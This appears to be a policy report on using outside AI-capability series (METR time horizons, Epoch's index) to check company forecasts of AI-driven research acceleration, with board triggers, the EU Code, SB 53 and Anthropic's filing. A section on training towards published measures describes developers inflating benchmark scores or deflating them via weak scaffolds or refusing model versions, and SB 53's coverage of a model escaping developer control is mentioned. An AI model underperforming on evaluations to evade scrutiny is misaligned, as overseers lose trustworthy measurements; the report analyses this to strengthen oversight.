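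Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met, since its policy counts it as met only "if we determine" that it is. That determination would affect how much outsiders learn, because it could trigger the policy's mandatory external review. The reviewer must comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. An estimate just below two, even an uncertain one, does not trigger this review.

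### What outsiders could reproduce

| Part of the conclusion | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's released models began improving faster in late 2025 | Yes, from Epoch's public scores |
| Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's earlier trend | Yes, though the size of the gap differs between indices |
| The faster pace continued after Mythos Preview | Partly, by fitting new lines to METR's published chart |
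| The unreleased models' scores are correct | No |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | No |
| AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration | No |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration within a year | No |

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the last of these findings significant. That finding also matters most for forecasts, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

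METR's time horizons offer only weak support for a doubling of Anthropic's pace. For models since 2023, the November update from Kinniment and colleagues implies a pace only about 1.2 times as fast as the previous tasks did. The update covers public models from many developers, so it doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. A director with only the time horizons would have had no reason to suspect the doubling.

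Epoch's index would have raised the suspicion, since the bend in Anthropic's own trend is visible there. It could not have shown whether the bend lasted into the company's newest models or what caused it. Anthropic could narrow the first gap by letting an outside group run public benchmarks on its unreleased models, which would not reveal how it trains them. Epoch's method could then place those models on the same scale as everyone else's. The cause is harder to establish, because the evidence that would separate AI's contribution from that of a new training method is what the company least wants its rivals to see.

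## Whether benchmark trends describe work inside AI companies

METR, Epoch and AISI measure progress mostly with tasks that come with full instructions and that a computer can score. Research at an AI company is often messier. The goal may be vague, the code may depend on years of earlier decisions, and it can take weeks to find out whether an experiment was worth running. Critics therefore object that outside trends don't describe the work that matters.

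The objection combines the claim that benchmarks exaggerate how much real work models can do today (an error in level) with the claim that they exaggerate how fast that amount is growing (an error in slope).

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic. It also objects that people who share the chart often imply that models "may soon replace a large proportion of human knowledge-workers". Even if the chart's slope is correct, that conclusion also depends on how well models do outside software.

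### METR's evidence on messy tasks

METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. In its original study, AI agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A program can pass every test and still be of little use to a colleague who has to understand and maintain it.

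The same problem affects SWE-bench, where a model gets credit if its fix passes the project's tests. A March 2026 METR note found that the projects' maintainers would refuse to merge many of the passing fixes. If they always rejected the same share, the scores would overstate models' ability, but time horizons would still grow at about the same rate. If the share fell as models improved, useful work would be growing faster than the scores.

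METR has also studied developers at work, and found that models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers, even though time horizons were rising quickly at the time. METR's newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up. So time horizons were a poor guide to how useful the early models were, but models did become more useful as the horizons rose.

The newer data probably understate the speed-up. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work much faster and didn't want to do it without AI. Many also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Studies of real work have biases too, and not always in the same direction as benchmarks.

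Giving everyone the same task avoids some of these problems. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from about four months of model progress. This suggests that recent benchmark gains carry over to people's work. But the pilot used only one task, and a computer could score it by timing the script.

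### What OpenAI and Google measure

OpenAI has published the more detailed figures on how its own researchers use AI. Its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, explains the method. An AI classifier examines the tasks researchers gave to coding agents and judges whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need to do them, and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome.

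In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed with newer figures. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports them:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

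OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the figures may not be comparable with those from September. It also warned that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. Such a change could matter a lot because success varies so much by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, raising the share of monitoring from 39% to 50% would lift the overall success rate from 46% to 52% even if the agents did not improve.

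Researchers could also give agents harder tasks over time. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that users of Codex, its coding agent, moved to longer and harder tasks as the agent improved. If OpenAI's researchers did the same, the company's success rates understate how much its agents have improved. But researchers may instead have learned which tasks agents fail at and stopped assigning them, in which case the rates overstate the improvement.

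OpenAI's measure leaves out uncertain outcomes, which probably makes agents look better, since they may do worst on tasks whose results are hard to judge. In this respect, the measure is somewhat like a benchmark.

Agents can contribute a lot even if they rarely succeed unaided. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so figures for unaided work would leave those successes out. In a survey that posed a hypothetical choice, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents.

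Google has published less about individual tasks. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and that AI has automated some components while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

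A steadily rising index is consistent with METR's exponential trend. Epoch AI's index has also risen in a straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizons have kept doubling. Google's index suggests that the company's pace hasn't changed much, unlike Anthropic's, but a capability index doesn't measure how much research the models are doing.

AI can do useful work even with a low success rate, as one of Google's own projects shows. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run on software with almost 17,000 tests. Google's engineers accepted two of the resulting optimisations and rejected four. These two cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40% and made the software load 21% faster. The source is a product launch post, so Google presumably chose a run that went well.

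### Naam's comparison

Naam makes the strongest attempt to quantify the difference between benchmarks and company work. He converts a model's score on Epoch's index into a METR time horizon at 80% success. He then uses OpenAI's and Google's data to estimate the length of internal task that agents complete 80% of the time, and compares that length with the METR time horizon.

For the companies' own models, this gives the earlier ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The best model in the field on 1 September 2026 had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

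The 26.7-hour figure, already doubtful given METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, also looks too high given METR's November results, which put the best models' 50% horizon at about 40 hours. METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when they came out. The 50% horizon was thus 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5, and about ten times for Claude Opus 4.6. Dividing 40 hours by these ratios gives an 80% horizon of roughly four to seven hours, which is about 20 to 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. METR's measurements therefore support something like Naam's 33 but not his 133.

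Naam also compares the internal figures with the original *AI 2027* scenario and gets ratios of 111 and 114. Part of that gap exists because the scenario predicted faster progress than the benchmark showed, not because benchmarks are unrealistic. A commenter on tdo's thread pointed out in 2025 that the scenario's curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. METR measured just over one hour for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

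The choice of 80% matters more. OpenAI's published success rates are enough for a rough calculation of both horizons, using METR's curve. The geometric middles of the two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart. In October, the natural logarithm of the odds of success fell from −0.16 in the shorter band to −0.62 in the longer one, a drop of 0.46 per doubling. Extending that line to even odds gives the 50% horizon, and extending it to odds of four to one gives the 80% horizon:

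| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, so his estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon seems reasonable. But the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% horizon. Agents improved relatively more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve and limited the growth of the 80% horizon. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled, but someone who looked only at the 80% horizon would conclude that the agents had barely improved.

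The 50% horizons are also more reliable here, because they are near the tasks OpenAI measured. The 80% horizons come from extending a line through two points to tasks about ten times shorter. Even at 50%, METR's horizon of 40 hours is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

Some of that 18-fold gap may come from the way each organisation counts hours. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the company's code, an hour-long task at OpenAI is harder than an hour-long task on METR's scale. If a newcomer would need three times as long, for example, the gap would shrink to sixfold. The tasks also differ in kind, since OpenAI's include whatever its researchers chose to delegate, while METR selects tasks that a program can score.

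### Three objections to Naam's comparison

Naam's post responds to three objections. The first is that Epoch's index is a poor basis for estimating time horizons. This is true for small differences, but the gap is too large for this to be the main explanation. At five index points per doubling, a 33-fold gap corresponds to 25 points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch's interval for a strong new model is only about three points either way. METR's direct measurements, which don't use the index, also show a large gap.

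Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google don't reflect the best AI in use. Public scores give little support for a large lead over OpenAI. In September, the two companies' best public models were within three points of each other on Epoch's general and software engineering indices, and a three-point lead corresponds to a horizon about one and a half times as long. Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead, and the company hasn't published comparable data on its researchers' tasks. But a lead at Anthropic would not explain the 33-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's internal horizon with the converted horizons of OpenAI's own models.

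The third reply, that some internal tasks were impossible, deserves more weight. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is really in the hardware, or to find an improvement that doesn't exist. METR's tasks have at least a valid scoring program, and for most of them a person has succeeded. If a share q of a company's tasks is impossible whatever their length, and p is the success rate on the rest, the observed success rate is (1 − q) × p. For 80% of all tasks to succeed, p must therefore be 0.8 ÷ (1 − q). With the steepness of 0.6 used earlier to illustrate METR's curve, impossible tasks shorten the horizons as follows:

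| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon shorter by a factor of | 80% horizon shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 1.8 | No task is short enough |

An 80% horizon is therefore extremely sensitive to tasks that no model could complete. The same adjustment makes OpenAI's progress look faster. If a fifth of its tasks had been impossible in both months, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would have more than doubled, from 19 minutes in March to 44 in October. Without the adjustment, the horizon grew 1.3-fold.

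This reply is limited because the figure of a fifth is only an assumption, and OpenAI's classifier may already have excluded some impossible tasks as uncertain. Failures caused by vague instructions or missing context also shouldn't count as impossible tasks, since handling those problems is part of a researcher's job. Impossible tasks could explain much of the apparent stagnation at 80%, but allowing for them in this example makes the October horizon less than three times as long, so most of the gap in level remains.

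### Which error harms a board's check

A constant error in level drops out of the board's check, which compares growth rates, but an error in slope does not. The invented company in the earlier example expected its time horizon to grow 1.5-fold in six months, which was 3.9 months of progress behind METR's November trend. The calculation can be repeated with the growth rates inferred from OpenAI's data:

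| Trend | Doubling time | Management's projection |
|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.9 months behind |
| OpenAI's internal work, 50% success | 5 months | 3.1 months behind |
| OpenAI's internal work, 80% success | 19 months | 4.9 months ahead |

At a 50% success rate, the projection still falls outside the board's two-month tolerance, so the directors would ask management the same questions. At 80%, management would appear to expect too much progress. A board therefore needs to choose both the success rate and the tolerance before making the comparison, and should compare a 50% projection only with a 50% trend.

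The evidence that benchmark trends greatly misstate the rate of progress is weaker than the evidence that they greatly misstate the level of capability. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, although the time horizons were very different, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Forecasts based on the pace of earlier AI progress haven't generally overestimated later progress either. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed predictions from the previous 18 months and found that experts, superforecasters and the public had mostly underestimated progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

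There are still reasons to expect AI to improve more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. Developers can train models directly on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI also expects its researchers to spend more of their effort over time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks. It therefore warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments.

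The error in level matters when a safeguard depends on a fixed task length. If the 50% horizon on internal work is 2.2 hours and doubles every five months, it will take about 21 months to reach the 40 hours that METR already reports. A company that planned a safeguard for models that can do a week's work would get very different dates from the two measures.

A board could learn more about how fast models are improving by asking management to run successive models on a fixed set of real internal tasks, as METR did with its fine-tuning script. The company would need to keep the tasks and their solutions out of its training data, and use judges who don't know which model produced each result. This test would keep the board from mistaking a change in researchers' habits for a change in the models.

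### When benchmarks are the better measure

The risk that AI will speed up AI research depends on how well agents do real work inside companies. If agents solve test problems but can't get research done, that risk is lower than the benchmarks suggest. Poor performance in everyday work is much less reassuring about the risk of misuse.

Many of the reasons benchmarks overstate productivity don't apply to attackers. An attacker has little reason to care whether code is readable or a maintainer would accept it, as long as it works. Attackers can also check many results automatically, because the program either gains access or it doesn't. Google's engineers spent time reviewing four Gemini optimisations that they then rejected, but an attacker can often discard a failure with much less effort and move on to another target. For example, an agent that succeeds against only 5% of 1,000 targets still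 breaks into 50.

For this reason, AISI's cyber results may be more relevant to misuse than OpenAI's record of completed research tasks. AISI's results could still overstate the danger, because its simulated networks have no defenders, and a real attacker may get caught after the first few failures. A board should adjust the results for this difference, which has little to do with whether agents are good at office work.

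Biology is harder to judge because success depends on physical work that a language model can't do. A correct protocol doesn't give a novice the skill to carry it out, and a failed experiment can waste weeks and scarce materials. Written tests could therefore overstate a model's help with biology more than hacking tests overstate its help with hacking. Laboratory trials with novices would be better evidence, but a company's figures on how often agents complete its programming tasks would not help.

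## Whether an outside series should trigger action or appear in company filings

Directors who compare a projection with outside data use it as background for their own judgement. A board could go further and adopt a rule that requires a review when an outside figure reaches a set value. The company could also publish the figure in a prospectus or a report to a regulator.

An error in an outside series does more harm the more a company has committed to using the series. Suppose METR's latest time horizon is 30% too long. Directors who read it as background would probably not be misled much, because they weigh it against everything else they know. A rule tied to the figure would force a review about six weeks early if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A company that printed the figure in a prospectus might have to correct it in public or defend it in court.

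### The case for a trigger

A trigger takes a decision away from people with an interest in the answer. Anthropic's acceleration threshold counts as crossed only if Anthropic determines that it is, and in August the company's private estimate was just under the line. With a rule based on an outside series, nobody at the company would have to make that judgement. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

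1. The series tracks the risk.
2. The company cannot influence it.
3. It arrives in time to act on.
4. Its definition stays the same.

The first premise is only partly true. METR's horizons are measured on tasks that a program can score, while the danger from automated research also depends on judgement, computing power and much else. A trigger based on them will therefore sometimes go off when nothing is wrong. If a dangerous acceleration happens in one half-year out of ten, and the trigger goes off in 80% of those half-years and 20% of the others, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. More than two in three alarms would be false, which is far too many for a rule that stops development but acceptable for one that takes a few people two weeks to carry out.

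Missed accelerations are a bigger problem. METR's time horizons gave little sign in 2026 that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. If the trigger in the example detected only 40% of real accelerations, the chance of one would fall only from 10% to just under 8% when the trigger didn't fire. A board can use a trigger to start a review, but shouldn't skip a review because the trigger hasn't fired.

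The second premise fails whenever a company decides what to release. A company that leads the field can keep a record score out of the public data by not releasing its best model. A board can avoid this by calculating the trigger from rivals' models, whose release the company doesn't control. But such a trigger wouldn't measure the company's own acceleration, so someone outside the forecasting team would also have to run the same tests on its internal models.

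Timing is harder to fix. METR's page went without a new value from 8 May until at least early October 2026. A board can allow for a delay by setting the trigger lower:

trigger value = danger value × 2^(−(L + P) ÷ D)

L is the delay before publication, P is the time the company needs to review and prepare, and D is the doubling time, all in months. Suppose a safeguard must be ready when horizons reach 40 hours, with L = 3, P = 4 and D = 3.6. The trigger should then be at about 10 hours. But if progress becomes twice as fast after that, horizons will go from 10 hours to 40 in about three and a half months, half the seven months allowed for publication and preparation. Cotra warns that acceleration could compound. In that case, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, and no fixed margin would be safe. Even so, a late outside warning can be better than internal monitoring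 alone, since Anthropic has told investors that it failed to notice a past acceleration in time.

METR's changes in early 2026 show what happens when the fourth premise fails. A hypothetical policy from December 2025 that required a review once a Claude model reached a five-hour horizon would not have applied to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then at 289 minutes, 11 minutes short. In January METR remeasured the same model on new tasks and got 320 minutes, which would have triggered the review. The correction in March, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%, could have put the model back below the threshold.

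A company can reduce this problem by naming the version in its rule and by measuring growth instead of a level. A company's own definitions may be no more stable, since Anthropic changed its threshold twice in 2026. METR at least has no obvious stake in whether a particular company has to hold a review.

### Training towards a published measure

Companies have a reason to influence a number once it has consequences for them. Developers usually want high benchmark scores because high scores attract customers. If a high score also triggered scrutiny, they would have a reason to want low scores as well.

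A developer that trains on tasks like METR's can lengthen its model's horizon without improving the model's other work as much. Suppose such training raises a model's success rate on five-hour tasks from 50% to 70%. On METR's curve, with the illustrative steepness of 0.6, the horizon becomes 2.7 times as long, and a trigger set at a fixed level goes off about five months early. Early triggers can do harm, because management may learn to blame alarms on inflated scores and then dismiss a real one.

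Inflated scores can also hide an acceleration. If a company trained heavily on test-like tasks during its baseline years, its past progress looks faster than it was. Its models then have to improve even faster for the measured pace to double.

Lowering a score is easier. A company could test its model with a weak scaffold, or give evaluators a version that refuses many of the tasks. Outsiders would struggle to prove that it had done so on purpose.

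The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, has partial safeguards against both kinds of manipulation. Companies that sign its safety chapter generally have to give some independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safety measures, which are less likely to refuse. They also promise not to train on the inputs or outputs of these tests without the evaluators' permission. This promise matters because running a secret task on a company's servers gives the company a copy of it.

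The promise doesn't prevent a company from writing similar tasks, so evaluators still need new ones. If a model passes 70% of 50 old tasks and 50% of 50 new ones of equal difficulty, the gap is 20 points with a standard error of about 10. That is barely enough to suggest that the old tasks have leaked or that the developer has trained on similar ones. The evidence would be even weaker if the tasks came in groups of similar problems.

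### When the series saturates or ends

A trigger tied to an outside series can stop working without anyone noticing. METR warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had then, so a rule set at 20 hours would have become unreliable just as models were getting close to that threshold. A publisher can also lose its funding or move on to other work. AISI had not published a second edition of its trends report ten months after the first.

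If the policy doesn't cover these cases, missing data has the same effect as good news. The board should therefore decide in advance what happens:

| Event | Rule to adopt in advance |
|---|---|
| Models exceed the range that the series can measure | Treat the trigger as crossed |
| The publisher changes its tasks or method | Recalculate the trigger using models measured both ways, and apply the stricter value until then |
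| Four months pass without a new value | Hold the review anyway |
| The publisher ends the series | Hold the review and choose a successor within a set time |

Four months is only an example, and a board that follows a slower series would allow more time. The first rule stops being useful once its series saturates, because every new model then crosses the trigger and directors learn nothing new from it. They then have to replace the trigger, and the person who runs the check should choose the replacement, not the forecasting team.

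### A trigger that compels a review

The premises are too weak to support an automatic halt, but they support a compulsory review. The review would begin if management's projection fell too far below the outside trend, or if one of the events in the table occurred. Someone independent of the forecasting team would investigate and report to the directors in writing by a fixed date, and would be free to conclude that nothing needs to change.

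Such a review may become a formality, with management giving the same explanation every time. An automatic pause would be harder to evade, but if most alarms are false, a company that had to stop work at each one would probably weaken or drop the rule. A reasonable compromise is for the company not to expand internal use of its newest model until the directors have the report. This gives management a reason to finish quickly, and a two-week review would do the company little harm.

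Even crossing Anthropic's own threshold doesn't by itself stop development, but it leads to an external review if the Risk Report is "significantly redacted". Anthropic lets the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board and the Trust each judge whether the redactions are significant, so directors don't have to wait for management. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the directors, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

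Anthropic also writes that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding consequences. A trigger based on an outside series would fit that description. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and the Board approves them, so directors who wanted a trigger sooner could put it in the Board's own procedures.

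### What the EU Code and SB 53 require

Neither the EU Code's provisions on assessing risk nor California's SB 53 names METR, Epoch or any other outside series. The Code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring the kind of comparison such a series allows.

The Code is voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

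Signatories of the Code must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The company may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made with other developers. METR's trend could support such an estimate, but companies don't have to use it.

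This estimate is close to the dated projection that Anthropic's policy doesn't require. It is part of the framework that signatories of the Code must give to the EU's AI Office without redactions, so a director of a signatory company can ask for an estimate that should already exist.

Signatories also commit to gathering "model-independent information" about each risk. The Code's suggested methods include "forecasting of general trends", with algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy as examples. Those are mostly inputs to AI development, whereas METR and Epoch measure its results. Another suggested method, studying the capabilities of other models on the market, is closer to METR's and Epoch's work. Companies can choose among the methods, so a company could comply without ever looking at an outside capability trend.

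An outside series could trigger a review under the Code. Signatories must reassess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it is no longer adequate, for example because a model has developed, or is likely to develop, materially different capabilities. If a company's projection were far below the outside trend and management couldn't explain why, directors could argue that this condition applied. Signatories must also allow a safety margin that accounts for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is a good reason to keep a record of past projections.

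METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template companies can work from, written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the Code and, to a lesser extent, on SB 53 and existing company policies.

SB 53 is binding and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its heaviest duties fall on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). These developers must publish a framework that describes their risk thresholds and how they use outside assessors, and review it at least once a year. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services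 a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

The law does not require companies to forecast capabilities. It covers catastrophes in which a model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Faster AI research could bring all of these closer, but a company can report on them without giving a figure for the pace of research.

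SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that reassured the public with an old METR trend while its own data showed much faster progress could have trouble using that defence.

### Anthropic's November filing

Anthropic has already told investors about its pace of development without citing an outside series. The first public version of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), has 335 pages, of which Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The risk factors include a warning that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

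Anthropic was more specific in an amendment on 2 November, writing that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Hunt, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, 2026). According to a Chinese translation of the passage in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic based this statement on internal estimates and on what it expected from its next models. It had not designated any current model as past the threshold and was still assessing the underlying data.

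Investors can't do much with the translated passage, which contains no growth rate, range or date. Hunt notes that the specific evidence behind the statement remains unclear. Anthropic was much more precise about money in the same amendment, reporting $17.0 billion in quarterly revenue and $895.4 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

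Since an expected doubling already counts under the policy, investors would also want to know how likely Anthropic considers one.

Epoch's public index could have documented the earlier speed-up in Anthropic's released models, but it could not have supported a forecast about the next models. METR's assessment, published three days after the amendment, would have been more useful. Its interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, so Anthropic could have been on either side of the threshold.

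A statement that METR published a certain figure on a certain date stays true even if METR later revises the figure. This matters because the possibility of revision may lead company lawyers to prefer vague wording. A figure that others can check also protects investors from exaggeration. IT之家 mentions the sceptical view that a prospectus is partly promotion, and that a company might claim to be close to self-improving AI because it sounds impressive. The US securities regulator doesn't settle whether such a claim is accurate. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement carries a notice that the regulator has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy.

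### What to state when citing a series

A short reference to an outside series can easily mislead. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay for the public, refers to the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete on their own" and links those words to METR's time horizons. But METR's best-known figures are for a 50% success rate, which few people would call reliable.

A company that cites a series in a filing should give enough detail for a reader to find the same number and see its limits. For METR's doubling time from January 2026, that would mean the following:

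| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 1.1, January 2026, before the correction in March |
| Measure | Doubling time of the 50% time horizon |
| Value and range | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Models covered | Released since 2023, from several developers, with no unreleased models |
| Effect of the company's own models | The same figure calculated without them |
| Known limits | Only tasks that a program can score; estimated human times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks |
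| Ties to the publisher | Whether the company gives METR free use of its models |
| Conversions | The method, if the company has converted a score from another index |

METR's trend was faster for models since 2024 than over the longer period, so the company should also either give both doubling times or explain its choice of starting year.

The company should also say whether its internal estimates differ materially from the outside figure, and in which direction. Otherwise, a company whose own models are improving twice as fast as before could accurately quote a slower public trend and still mislead investors. The company can disclose this difference without revealing how it trains its models. If METR or Epoch later revises the figure, the company can give both the old and new values in its next filing, so that readers don't mistake a change of method for a change in the models.
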